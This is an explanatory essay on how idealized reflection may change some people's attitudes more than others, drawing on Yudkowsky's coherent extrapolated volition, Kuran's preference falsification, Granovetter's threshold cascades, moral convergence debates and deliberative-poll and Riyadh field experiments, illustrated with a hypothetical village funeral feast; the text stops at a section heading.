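# When idealized reflection changes some people's views and not others', and in what order

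## Idealized reflection, private attitudes and cascades

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person gains information, time and self-knowledge and revises their attitudes accordingly. Some philosophers, and some people who work on what advanced AI should aim at, use it as a standard for what a person really wants, which they take to be what the person would want after reflecting well. The standard is easiest to apply to a group when reflection moves everyone the same way, but often it might not. Reflection is asymmetric when it changes some people's attitudes and not others', or changes them by different amounts or in different directions.

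In a hypothetical village of ten households, a family holds a funeral feast whenever a member dies. The feast costs most of a year's savings, and every family has always given one, though most privately dislike the custom. Suppose that, with enough time and information, two households would openly refuse to give another feast, while the other eight would still grumble in private and be unwilling to go first. This description doesn't settle whether the custom would end, or whether it matters which of the two households reflects first, because it leaves out how the eight respond when they see a neighbour refuse and whether the two learn, while reflecting, that their neighbours also dislike the feast.

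### What people would want on reflection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a standard of this kind as the starting goal for a superintelligent machine. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. Finding Fred's volition about the boxes requires correcting only one belief. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, finding his volition about the code of an AI would take years of imagined education, and different courses of education would probably lead to different code.

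Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". The earlier example of Fred's boxes illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way if given another week. Being more the people we wished we were lets someone's ideals overrule their desires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but in fact out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would strengthen over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

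The clause most relevant to the village is "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky rejects any model that extrapolates the person you would become by deciding everything "alone in a padded cell". Such a model would be inaccurate because people live among other people. He also thinks that some social forces make people nicer, and he wants the extrapolation to include them. It need not include every social force, because people might judge some not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash television.

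The clause distinguishes two possible results of reflection. An isolated endpoint is the attitude a person would reach by reflecting without learning what others think. A joint endpoint is the attitude a person would reach if everyone reflected and took account of the attitudes the others reached. For example, a family reflecting alone might conclude that the feast is a waste of money but that they owe it to neighbours who care about it. If the neighbours reflected too, the family might discover that they care no more about the feast than the family does.

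Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives a shorter list of conditions: what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The list omits growing up together, but other people may still influence a household's views through the first condition, since a household that knew everything the AI knew would presumably know what its neighbours privately think.

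The other clauses of the 2004 definition deal with combining different people's wishes. The machine should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and people's own considered wishes should govern how it extrapolates and interprets them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than steering towards something specific. Later in the same document he makes these weighting rules optional, because he fears they would make the starting design too hard to change. Where extrapolated wishes do not cohere at all, the advice on Arbital is to leave the matter alone. For example, an AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would agree on that, but should not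 interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. Whether the feast is more like the paperclips or the pizza depends a good deal on whether the wishes of the eight unchanged households are judged by what they think or by what they do.

Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in an extrapolated volition. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on factors that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. In the last case, your extrapolated volition has spread because several outcomes remain probable. A village that will certainly split two against eight has plenty of disagreement but no spread. It would have spread if the feast would end when one household reflected first and survive when the other did, and nothing determined which went first, even if each household's reasoning were predictable. In such cases,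 Yudkowsky advises leaving options open and waiting for people to decide.

### Private attitudes and public stances

The households that dislike the feast but keep giving it have a current attitude, which is what they privately think now, and a public stance, which is what they openly say or do. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on the gap between the two. He calls the position a person would take in a secret ballot their private preference, and the one they convey to others their public preference. Preference falsification is conveying a preference that differs from the private one.

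In Kuran's model, a person weighs two benefits when choosing a public stance. One is reputation, which grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side. The other is integrity, which is greatest when the public stance matches the private attitude. Kuran leaves out the person's own influence on the collective outcome because it is so slight.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works in the village, if each household is treated as a single person. Suppose either stance brings 1 point of reputation plus 9 times the share of the village that takes it, and integrity is worth up to 6 points. When everybody observes the feast, a villager who wholly opposes it gets 10 points by conforming (10 for reputation, none for integrity) and 7 by refusing (1 for reputation, 6 for integrity), so she conforms. If a sixth of the village has refused, the two stances are level at 8.5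 points, and beyond a sixth she refuses too. A villager with a milder dislike, three quarters of the way from full support to full opposition, refuses only when more than a third of the village has.

Kuran concludes that a change in private preferences can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. In one of his examples, opposition grows to include everyone if people expect more than 20% to join it, and shrinks to nothing if they expect less. When he shifts private preferences so that a fifth of the population wholly favours the opposition, the tipping point falls only to 15%, and there is still no opposition if people expect none. This is awkward for idealized reflection, since a procedure could change many minds without changing what people do at all.

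The result, however, assumes that integrity is never worth enough for anyone to refuse alone. If its top value in the village rises from 6 points to 10, the wholly opposed villager refuses on her own, by 11 points to 10. The model separates what people privately think of the feast from how much it bothers them to pretend, and reflection could change either. Knowing more would presumably change mainly what they think of the feast, while becoming more the people they wished to be could easily change how much pretending bothers them.

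Kuran's historical cases suggest how badly people can misjudge private attitudes from public ones. In September 1977, a CIA study concluded that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure. The monarchy ended sixteen months later. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced the Shah, was telling close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest. Kuran chose these revolutions because they surprised everyone, so they are better evidence that hidden opposition can exist than that it is common.

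Preference falsification can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people hold a view but each believes that few others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) takes the term from Robert Merton and applies it to couples who adopt family planning but keep quiet because being known as one of a few adopters would harm them. There may already be enough adopters to persuade other couples, but those couples do not know this and so do nothing. Preference falsification can also occur without this mistake. In a village where everybody knows that everybody is pretending, people may still pretend, and telling them their neighbours' true attitudes gives them no new information.

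### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter studied what happens when each person's action depends on how many others have acted. In the village, a person's threshold is the number of others who must already openly support a change before that person will. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A cascade is a chain like this, in which each person's change of stance brings others to their thresholds.

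If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot shrinks from 100 people to one. One rioter and 99 onlookers is a resting point, meaning that nobody would change their stance given what the others are doing.

If r(t) is the proportion rioting at time t, and F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade in a group of N people: at every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. Granovetter's altered crowd fails at L = 1, where only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. A crowd in which everyone has a threshold of 1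 fails at L = 0, because nobody will start, although everyone would join once one person did.

Granovetter considers crowds of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are normally distributed around a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that value, almost everyone does. Reflection that made some people readier to act and others more reluctant, by equal amounts, could therefore lead almost everyone in a group to act without changing the group's average threshold.

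The outcome's sensitivity to exactly who is in the group depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly, so it is risky to rely on it heavily. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the number of participants approaches and passes a person's threshold. In their simulations, a small amount of this randomness removed most of the sensitivity, because somebody usually acted before their threshold was reached and kept the cascade going. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so randomness would reduce the sensitivity less in a village of ten than in a city.

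A person's threshold for joining in depends only partly on what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or even particularly want to do it, but who would have lost status by saying so. Their thresholds were low despite their moral views. Reflection can therefore change someone's moral view a great deal and their threshold very little.

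A threshold is only the simplest kind of response rule, which describes what a person would think or do for each possible pattern of others' attitudes or stances. Granovetter gives the counterexample of a diner in a strange town who avoids a restaurant both when it is nearly empty and when it is packed, so no single threshold describes her behavior.

### Two meanings of "who moves first"

People who ask who moves first may be asking in what order people act, given their thresholds, or whose thresholds change at all. Granovetter insists on this distinction, pointing out that members of a lynch mob may behave in ways they never have before while their dispositions to act stay the same.

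The village example shows how different the two questions are. Suppose households A to J have thresholds of 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, in that order, for refusing the feast. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody refuses. Now suppose reflection would lower A's threshold to 0 and one other household's to 1.

| Households that reflect | Households refusing at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
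| B only | 0 |
| A and B, in either order | 10 |
| A and C, in either order | 2 |

Changing B ends the custom but changing C does not, even though B was among the more reluctant households and C was the readiest of all. Household D will refuse only after three others have, and C was due to be the third. If C refuses second instead, no other household is ready to refuse third, so D does not refuse.

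The order of reflection makes no difference to any of these totals. A refuses as soon as it has reflected, and B refuses once both have, whichever reflects first. The order in which people act also makes no difference to the total in any group with fixed thresholds, so long as nobody goes back on a refusal and everyone whose threshold is met gets a chance to act. Suppose one sequence brought in somebody whom another left out, and take the first such person. Everyone who acted before her in the first sequence also acts at some point in the second, so her threshold is met there and she acts too. Macy and Evtushenko let people drop out again and still got nearly identical results whether everybody decided at once or one at a time.

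*Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds* (Xue 2006) shows that when people look ahead, the timing of their decisions can matter even if their preferences stay the same. Xue discusses the students on hunger strike in Tiananmen Square in 1989, whose leaders asked them all to announce at the same moment whether they would stay or leave. Most said they would stay, although Xue speculates that most would rather have left. In the model, leaving is shameful and irreversible, it benefits students only if everyone leaves, and there is a small chance that any given student would stay no matter what. When the students must decide simultaneously, under some conditions they all stay. When they can decide in turn, a student who leaves early can hope that others will follow, and the probability that everyone leaves approaches one as students who would stay no matter what become rarer.

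The same two outcomes for the feast can therefore have different causes. To work out what a group would want on reflection, we need to answer three questions. Whose views does reflection change, and by how much? What does each person learn about the others' views during the process, and are those their current views or the ones they would come to hold? With both of those fixed, can the same individual revisions still lead to different collective outcomes if people make them in a different order?

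## Why reflection may change some people and not others

People can differ in whether reflection changes their attitudes, in which direction, how far, and how soon. Suppose five villagers each rate the funeral feast from 0 (it should end) to 10 (it must continue). Reflection leaves Anna at 8 but moves Ben from 8 to 2. Clara falls only from 8 to 6, while Daniel rises from 5 to 9. Eva also goes from 8 to 2, but she takes much longer than Ben.

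Given unlimited time, the difference between Ben and Eva disappears, but the other differences remain. Suppose Ben closes half of his remaining distance to 2 every year, and Eva closes half of hers every ten years. After ten years, Ben is almost at 2 and Eva is at 5. After a century, she is almost at 2 as well. Someone who starts at a and has an endpoint of e eventually changes by e − a, however quickly they get there. Speed still matters if the procedure stops after ten years, when Ben is against the feast and Eva is undecided. It also matters if other people react along the way, since a neighbour who asks Eva for guidance in the tenth year will get a different answer from one who asks in the hundredth.

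Uneven change can end in agreement. If Ben falls from 8 to 2 and his cousin falls from 3 to 2, reflection has changed Ben six times as much, and they now agree. If everybody in the village fell by two points, reflection would be symmetric and every disagreement would remain. So when people start with different views and end up agreeing, reflection must have been asymmetric. The cases that cause trouble for a group are those where people's views differ after reflection.

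Besides counting points on a scale, we can measure how far someone has moved by what Yudkowsky calls "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain their extrapolated volition to their present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it; at a medium distance, they would first need long education and argument; at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Ben might drop to 2 as soon as he saw the accounts, while Eva might do so only after years of rethinking what the living owe the dead. Yudkowsky would have an AI be much more cautious about acting on distant wishes than near ones, though it could fairly readily treat distant wishes as warnings against an action. Ben and Eva could therefore have unequal influence on the result despite reaching the same endpoint.

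### Where the differences come from

The most obvious reason reflection affects people differently is that they lack different pieces of information. A villager who keeps the burial society's books already knows what a funeral feast costs, so being told won't change her view, but it may shock her neighbour. Yudkowsky expects knowing more to bring people's wishes closer together, because some disagreements rest on different guesses about simple facts. That seems right where people want the same thing. But if everyone learns that the poorest families eat meat only at funerals, someone who mainly wants the poor to eat well may become keener on the feast, while someone who mainly wants them not to depend on charity may turn against it.

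People may also start with different values, and correcting their beliefs need not remove the difference. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people with very strange values who have made no factual mistakes and whose values do not conflict with one another. One is a Caligula who aims only to maximize other people's suffering. Another, taken from Derek Parfit, cares about his own pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. More information and time would give neither of them a reason to change that they could recognize given their current values.

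A third source of difference is how people reflect. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, distinguishes conservative from open-minded reflection strategies. Someone with a conservative strategy holds on to some convictions, or to a way of reasoning about morality, and reflects within those limits. At the extreme, they have made up their mind and gain nothing from further reflection. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions, without favouring any view. If Anna reflects conservatively and Ben open-mindedly, they could start with the same attitude, read the same books and finish six points apart.

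Gloor thinks neither of these strategies is simply better, so there is no clear case for a procedure that imposes one on everyone. An open-minded person has to become more conservative eventually, or the reflection never produces an answer. Gloor doesn't think the right moment to do this is the same for everyone, because he doubts that there are moral facts for everyone to discover and thinks people partly create their values by committing to them. If there were such facts, the right moment would be when the person could see them. Gloor also points out that the open-minded person has already made many decisions, such as whether to reflect alone and risk loneliness or with others whose opinions will influence them. If someone is competent to make those decisions before reflecting, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also be allowed to decide that cruelty is wrong.

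This argument is persuasive against the two extremes, which Gloor thinks would suit very few people, but it is less reassuring about the middle. He traces people's strategies partly to their intellectual history and to traits such as their need for definite answers. If a person's endpoint depends on traits like these, it looks less like a discovery about what they really want. Gloor allows for this, and calls a person's values under-defined when small differences in how the reflection is set up would lead them to confident but very different conclusions. Such a person's extrapolated volition shows spread, in Yudkowsky's sense, even when considered alone.

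Finally, some people may refuse to reflect. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred will not discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls a self-contradictory volition like this muddled. In ordinary life, Yudkowsky thinks, we should respect someone who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too fond of running one another's lives for their own good. He does not apply this rule to a superintelligent machine. Whoever designs a reflection procedure must therefore choose between leaving a refuser's attitude unchanged and working out what the refuser would think if they did reflect. Leaving it unchanged will cause some of the asymmetry in the results, and no amount of information will remove that part.

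### Would fully rational people agree?

Some philosophers would deny that lasting differences of this kind can survive ideal reflection. Michael Smith gave the best-known argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

1. What someone has reason to do in given circumstances is what they would want done in those circumstances if they were fully rational, meaning that they had all the relevant true beliefs, had no false ones and deliberated correctly.
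2. Reasons are not relative to the person speaking. If Anna thinks there is reason to keep the feast and Ben thinks there isn't, they contradict each other, and at least one of them is wrong.
3. Both of these can be true only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances.
4. There are reasons of this kind.
5. So fully rational people would converge.

If this is right, and Anna and Ben still disagree about the same circumstances after reflecting, at least one of them is not yet fully idealized. That person must still have a false belief to correct, a fact to learn or a desire that does not fit with the rest.

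Smith counts a person's tastes and situation among their circumstances, so a rich family and a poor one could rationally do different things about the feast. He does rule out two fully rational people disagreeing about what the poor family should do. But even if people would converge on the same answer, reflection could change some of them much more than others, as the case of Ben and his cousin showed.

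The first two premises are about what we mean by a reason, and many philosophers reject one or the other, but the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Smith did not claim to prove it from the meaning of words. He accepted that fully rational people might not converge, in which case there would be no reasons of the sort he described. His evidence that they would converge was that moral argument often produces agreement, and that people have settled some moral questions that once divided them, such as whether slavery is permissible.

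Opponents reply that this assumes convergence instead of showing it. They can argue that if "fully rational" means only well informed and coherent, Street's Caligula seems to qualify, and he does not converge with anyone. If it also means having sensible values, Caligula does not qualify, but then convergence follows from the definition, and there is no reason to expect it from a procedure that gives people only information, time and self-knowledge. Past agreement is also weak support for convergence. People who came to agree about slavery already had a lot in common, and some of the agreement may have been only in public stances.

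Street also explains why her opponents' intuitions seem so strong. When we imagine Caligula, we usually picture a human being with other concerns that conflict with his cruelty. A Caligula with no such concerns would be much more alien, and Street thinks it is then less absurd to accept that he has no reason to stop. This helps her case that such people are possible, but it also limits what we can learn about a village from the example. Real villagers share many values, so Smith could be wrong about all possible rational beings and still be nearly right about the villagers.

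Even people who share the same values might disagree after reflection. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) study reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when their general principles fit their judgments about particular cases. They distinguish one person settling on a single equilibrium from different people settling on the same one. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had already argued that the first does not guarantee the second, because people may start in different places. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that the first does not guarantee the second even if everyone starts in the same place.

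Their reason is that the method leaves people choices. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, a person can ignore the intuition, put the case aside for now, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Suppose Anna and Ben, in the village, both believe that a custom is worth keeping only if it does more good than harm, and both feel that it would be shameful to bury their mother without a feast. Ben decides that the feeling is just habit and ignores it. Anna decides that the principle was too simple and adds an exception for duties to the dead. They now disagree about the feast, though both have applied the method correctly.

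Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a computer model of this process, representing each case as a string of yes-or-no features. They guaranteed that every simulated person would reach an equilibrium. They also tried giving people the same intuitions, the same starting principles, the same ways of revising those principles and similar habits for dealing with conflicts. Getting a whole community to settle on a few equilibria was still surprisingly hard. Because they made choices that favoured the method, they expect real people to find agreement even harder.

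In an earlier model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun, a person weighs how well a theory accounts for their commitments, how systematic the theory is, and how faithful their revised commitments are to their original ones. Someone who gives more weight to faithfulness will presumably tend to change less, which is a fairly exact version of Gloor's conservative strategy.

The model weakens the inference that if people still disagree, their idealization is incomplete. Anna and Ben could disagree at the end even though neither has a fact left to learn or an inconsistency left to fix. But the model doesn't show that real people would diverge, because a string of yes-or-no features leaves out most of what makes people change their minds. The simulated people also never talk to one another, so the model only covers where people end up when they reflect alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter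 suspect that when real communities agree, interaction has helped them to.

### If only a fifth become kinder

Yudkowsky worried about what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, cared about being nice, or fell into the "niceness attractor" when extrapolated. An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards and then stay in. The other 80%, whom he calls bastards, would not vote to send themselves to hell, because ordinary selfishness would stop them. But they might vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule would not harm the 80%, so it would pass. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the process, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too.

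For this to happen, reflection only has to leave the 80% as they are, not make them worse. Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting people's wishes to add up does not help much here. He argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone and so wanted compatible things. But selfish people do not always want opposite things, and they can agree on a rule that leaves each of them free to do as they please.

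Yudkowsky calls the scenario a real possibility under his proposal and declines to rule it out in advance. He thinks programmers who kept adjusting the process until it gave the answer they wanted might as well abandon it, and that they might also block a result that made more sense than they realized. He would let them refuse to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try again with a different starting point, such as an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. He suggests a limit of about three attempts, because anyone who looks through many more is just picking the outcome they like.

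These fallbacks avoid the asymmetry by changing whose reflection counts. They also fit badly with his objection, later in the same document, to giving wise and kind people extra weight. He says programmers who supplied their own definitions of wisdom and kindness would be taking over the world by proxy. Somebody would have to define niceness to build the imaginary civilization, so it's difficult to see how that fallback escapes the objection.

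The scenario's likelihood depends on how many people want to be better than they are. Yudkowsky suspects that most do and that the wish is common to all cultures, but he labels this reasoning worthless. The nearest thing to evidence comes from studies that give ordinary people information and time, then see whose views change.

### Who changed in deliberative polls

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of the public for their opinions, brings them together to discuss the issues, and then asks again. Its designers want to know what the public would think under good conditions, which is close to asking what people would think after idealized reflection. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a large deliberative poll, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas.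 They read briefing papers that gave the best arguments on each side, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. Before and after the event, they privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without attending, and their answers changed very little.

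Fishkin and colleagues focus on 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats began far apart. If we count the changes in party averages that they mark as statistically significant, only Republicans moved on nine proposals, only Democrats on five, both parties on seven, and neither on four. The remaining proposal was a $15 minimum wage, where they mark neither party's change as significant even though the Democrats' average fell by almost two points. One-sided change was common, occurring on at least 14 of the 26 proposals.

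Which party moved depended on the subject. Average support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, fell from 7.52 to 5.72 among Republicans and stayed near 1.9 among Democrats. Average support for free tuition at public universities for students who could not otherwise afford it fell from 7.58 to 6.47 among Democrats and stayed near 2.6 among Republicans. So these results do not suggest that the population divides into people who change when they reflect and people who don't. When both parties moved, they always moved in the same direction, though often by different amounts. For example, support for cutting refugee numbers fell by 2.33 points among Republicans and 0.91 among Democrats.

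Some of the unevenness may be due only to where people started. Democrats rated the Paris climate agreement at 8.9 out of 10 before the weekend, so their rating could rise by at most 1.1 points, and it rose by less than 0.2. Republicans started at 3.7 and rose by 0.8. People will look unmoved by reflection if they already hold the view it would lead them to, or if their rating is already at the end of the scale.

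People who gave the most extreme answers moved toward the middle on average. Democrats who had rated a government savings bond for every newborn child at 10 gave it an average of 4.56 afterwards. Republicans who had rated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, at 0 gave it an average of 5.05. People at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so we'd expect some of this movement in any repeated survey, but Fishkin and colleagues found that the changes on all 26 proposals were still significant when compared with the control group. However, extreme answers aren't necessarily firmly held, so these results don't show that Gloor's conservative reflectors would change their views.

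A more recent poll shows parties moving in opposite directions as well. In June 2025, 175 Pennsylvania voters met in Philadelphia for a similar weekend, with a control group of 502. The table shows the percentage of each party who supported some of the proposals before and after the weekend. The figures come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025), which counts people who lean towards a party as members of it.

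| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for rural hospitals to hire nurses and physicians | 83 → 72 | 89 → 97 | 73 → 94 |
| Tax credits for expanding rural health care | 81 → 87 | 88 → 88 | 77 → 90 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 9 → 29 | 41 → 69 | 21 → 53 |
| Military support for Taiwan if China invades | 42 → 72 | 30 → 69 | 29 → 56 |
| Grants to community land trusts for housing | 54 → 44 | 81 → 55 | about 41 throughout |
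| A state savings bond for each newborn | 32 → 18 | 57 → 50 | 48 → 27 |

Overall support for the hospital grants was 85% both before and after people weighed the same arguments about cost and recruitment, but Republicans became less supportive and everyone else more so. One explanation is that the groups gave the arguments different weight because they had different values. This single case could easily be due to chance, though, because there were only 175 people split into three groups, and dozens of proposals in which to look for such a pattern.

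Either weekend may be a poor guide to what ideal reflection would do, partly because time was short and some of the changes did not last. In Dallas each session lasted 90 minutes, and if each of the five subjects had one group session and one expert panel, that comes to about 19 minutes per proposal. People who did not change their views in that time may only have been slower than those who did, and with unlimited time that difference would disappear. Fishkin and colleagues mention that some effects faded, although differences in how people intended to vote were still large more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), in teaching material about the experiment, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Views reached through ideal reflection should be ones people keep, at least while they still have the information that led to them.

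It is also hard to tell what caused the changes. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process found little or no change among people who received only the information. The discussion seems to matter, but it could work by giving people better reasons or by making them like each other more. In Dallas, Democrats' average warmth towards the other party rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale, and Republicans' rose by 14. If people moved towards views because they had come to like those who held them, extrapolating each person alone would miss the effect, and the designers of a procedure that extrapolated people together would have to decide whether to keep it.

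Party averages can also hide individual changes. If ten Democrats' scores rise by three points and ten fall by three, the average stays the same, although all twenty people have changed. The 14 one-sided results in Dallas therefore show which group's average moved, but not how many people in the other group changed their minds.

Both polls covered a proposed savings bond for newborns, and Democratic support for it fell from 62% to 21% in Dallas but only from 57% to 50% in Philadelphia. The proposals were not identical, since one was for a national bond and the other for a state one, and the samples came from different places six years apart. Even so, a weekend of discussion lowered Democrats' support for much the same idea by 41 points in one poll and only 7 in the other, so either result alone is a poor guide to where those Democrats would end up if they kept reflecting.

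## Whether people learn others' attitudes from before or after reflection

The voters in Dallas learned one another's views while those views were still changing. The designer of an idealized reflection could control more exactly which views people learn. Knowing everything relevant includes knowing what the neighbours think, but that could mean each neighbour's current attitude, the attitude they would reach by reflecting alone, or the attitude they would reach by reflecting with others.

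The choice can change the result even if nothing else varies. Suppose Grace and Hugo live in the village with the funeral feasts, and let 0 mean wanting to keep the feast and 1 mean wanting to end it. Both are at 0 now. If they reflected alone, Grace would stay at 0 and Hugo would move to 1. Instead, each ends up halfway between the position they would reach alone and the attitude they learn the other has.

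If they learn each other's current attitudes, both hear "0". Grace stays at 0, and Hugo goes to 0.5, halfway between his isolated endpoint of 1 and her 0. If they learn each other's isolated endpoints, Grace hears "1", Hugo hears "0", and both move to 0.5. At the joint endpoint, each must be halfway between their own isolated endpoint and the other's final attitude. If g is Grace's final attitude and h is Hugo's, then g = h/2 and h = 1/2 + g/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives g = 1/4 + g/4, so g is 1/3 and h is 2/3.

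| What each learns about the other | Grace ends at | Hugo ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Current attitude | 0 | 0.5 |
| Isolated endpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint endpoint | 1/3 | 2/3 |

So the same two people, with the same values and the same willingness to listen, can end up in complete disagreement, complete agreement or somewhere in between. The agreement in the third row is rather fragile. Grace moved to 0.5 because she heard that Hugo was at 1, but by then he was at 0.5 too. If she found this out, she would move down to 0.25.

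### Revealing what people think now

Others' current attitudes have the advantage of being facts, which a secret ballot can discover without a theory of ideal reflection. They are also the attitudes people will have to live with if the reflection remains hypothetical. People often misjudge them, as in pluralistic ignorance, so revealing them can correct a real mistake.

An experiment in Riyadh shows how much such a correction can do. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied what young married men in Saudi Arabia thought about women working outside the home. By custom, husbands there usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. In October 2017, 500 men aged 18 to 35, all with some college education, attended sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his session.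 The men answered anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had said yes. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Although 87% had said yes, the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

A random half of the men then saw a chart of how their session had answered. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her job openings. Sign-ups were 23.5% among men who had not seen the chart and 32.0% among those who had. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-ups rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among men who had guessed too high, sign-ups fell slightly, from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be chance. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant either, but men whose beliefs needed a larger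 correction did sign up more often after seeing the chart.

Some effects remained three to five months later, when the researchers phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381. In the group that had seen the chart, 16.2% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% in the other group, and 5.8% said their wives had interviewed for one, compared with 1.1%. The share whose wives worked outside the home was also higher, at 9.4% compared with 7.4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

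Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the chart changed those opinions. Most of the men already supported women working, and the effect was the same size among them alone. The most likely explanation is that the chart made these men more willing to act publicly on a view they already held, as in Kuran's model, without changing their private attitudes. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, sign-ups rose by about 11 points, from 11%. The chart may have persuaded some of them or made them worry about looking backward, but the group was so small that the rise could also be luck. In Riyadh, a procedure that counts what people would do after learning their neighbours' attitudes might give a very different answer from one that counts what they would think.

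The information also affected women. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of about 1,500 young married men in a national survey had supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

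The men who said yes may have done so only because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues gave half of the men in the national survey a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. By comparing responses to lists with and without the statement about women working, they estimated 80% support, close to the 82% who said yes when asked directly. So the chart probably did show what the men currently thought about that question.

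Asking a different question could have revealed something different. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. But the pattern differed markedly on three questions about how mothers' jobs affect their families. Similarly, a villager could think families should be free to skip the feast and still think badly of a family that did. Whoever reveals the current attitudes has to decide which of these two opinions to ask about.

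Current attitudes can also go out of date. This may happen slowly in practice. In a national survey in 2010–2011, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 already supported women working outside the home. But idealized reflection is meant to find out what people would think after their attitudes had changed, so current attitudes are likely to go out of date. Suppose every household in the village would move from 0 to 1 by reflecting alone, and each gives half weight to its neighbours' current attitudes. They would all stop at 0.5, held back by a view that none of them would hold after reflecting. If they instead learned their neighbours' isolated or joint endpoints, they would all reach 1.

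A household that knew its neighbours had not yet reflected could discount their attitudes. But how much to discount them depends on what the neighbours would think after reflecting, and a household that knew that would have little use for their current attitudes in judging the merits of the feast. It could still use those attitudes to predict who would be upset tomorrow if it refused to give a feast.

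### Revealing where people would end up alone

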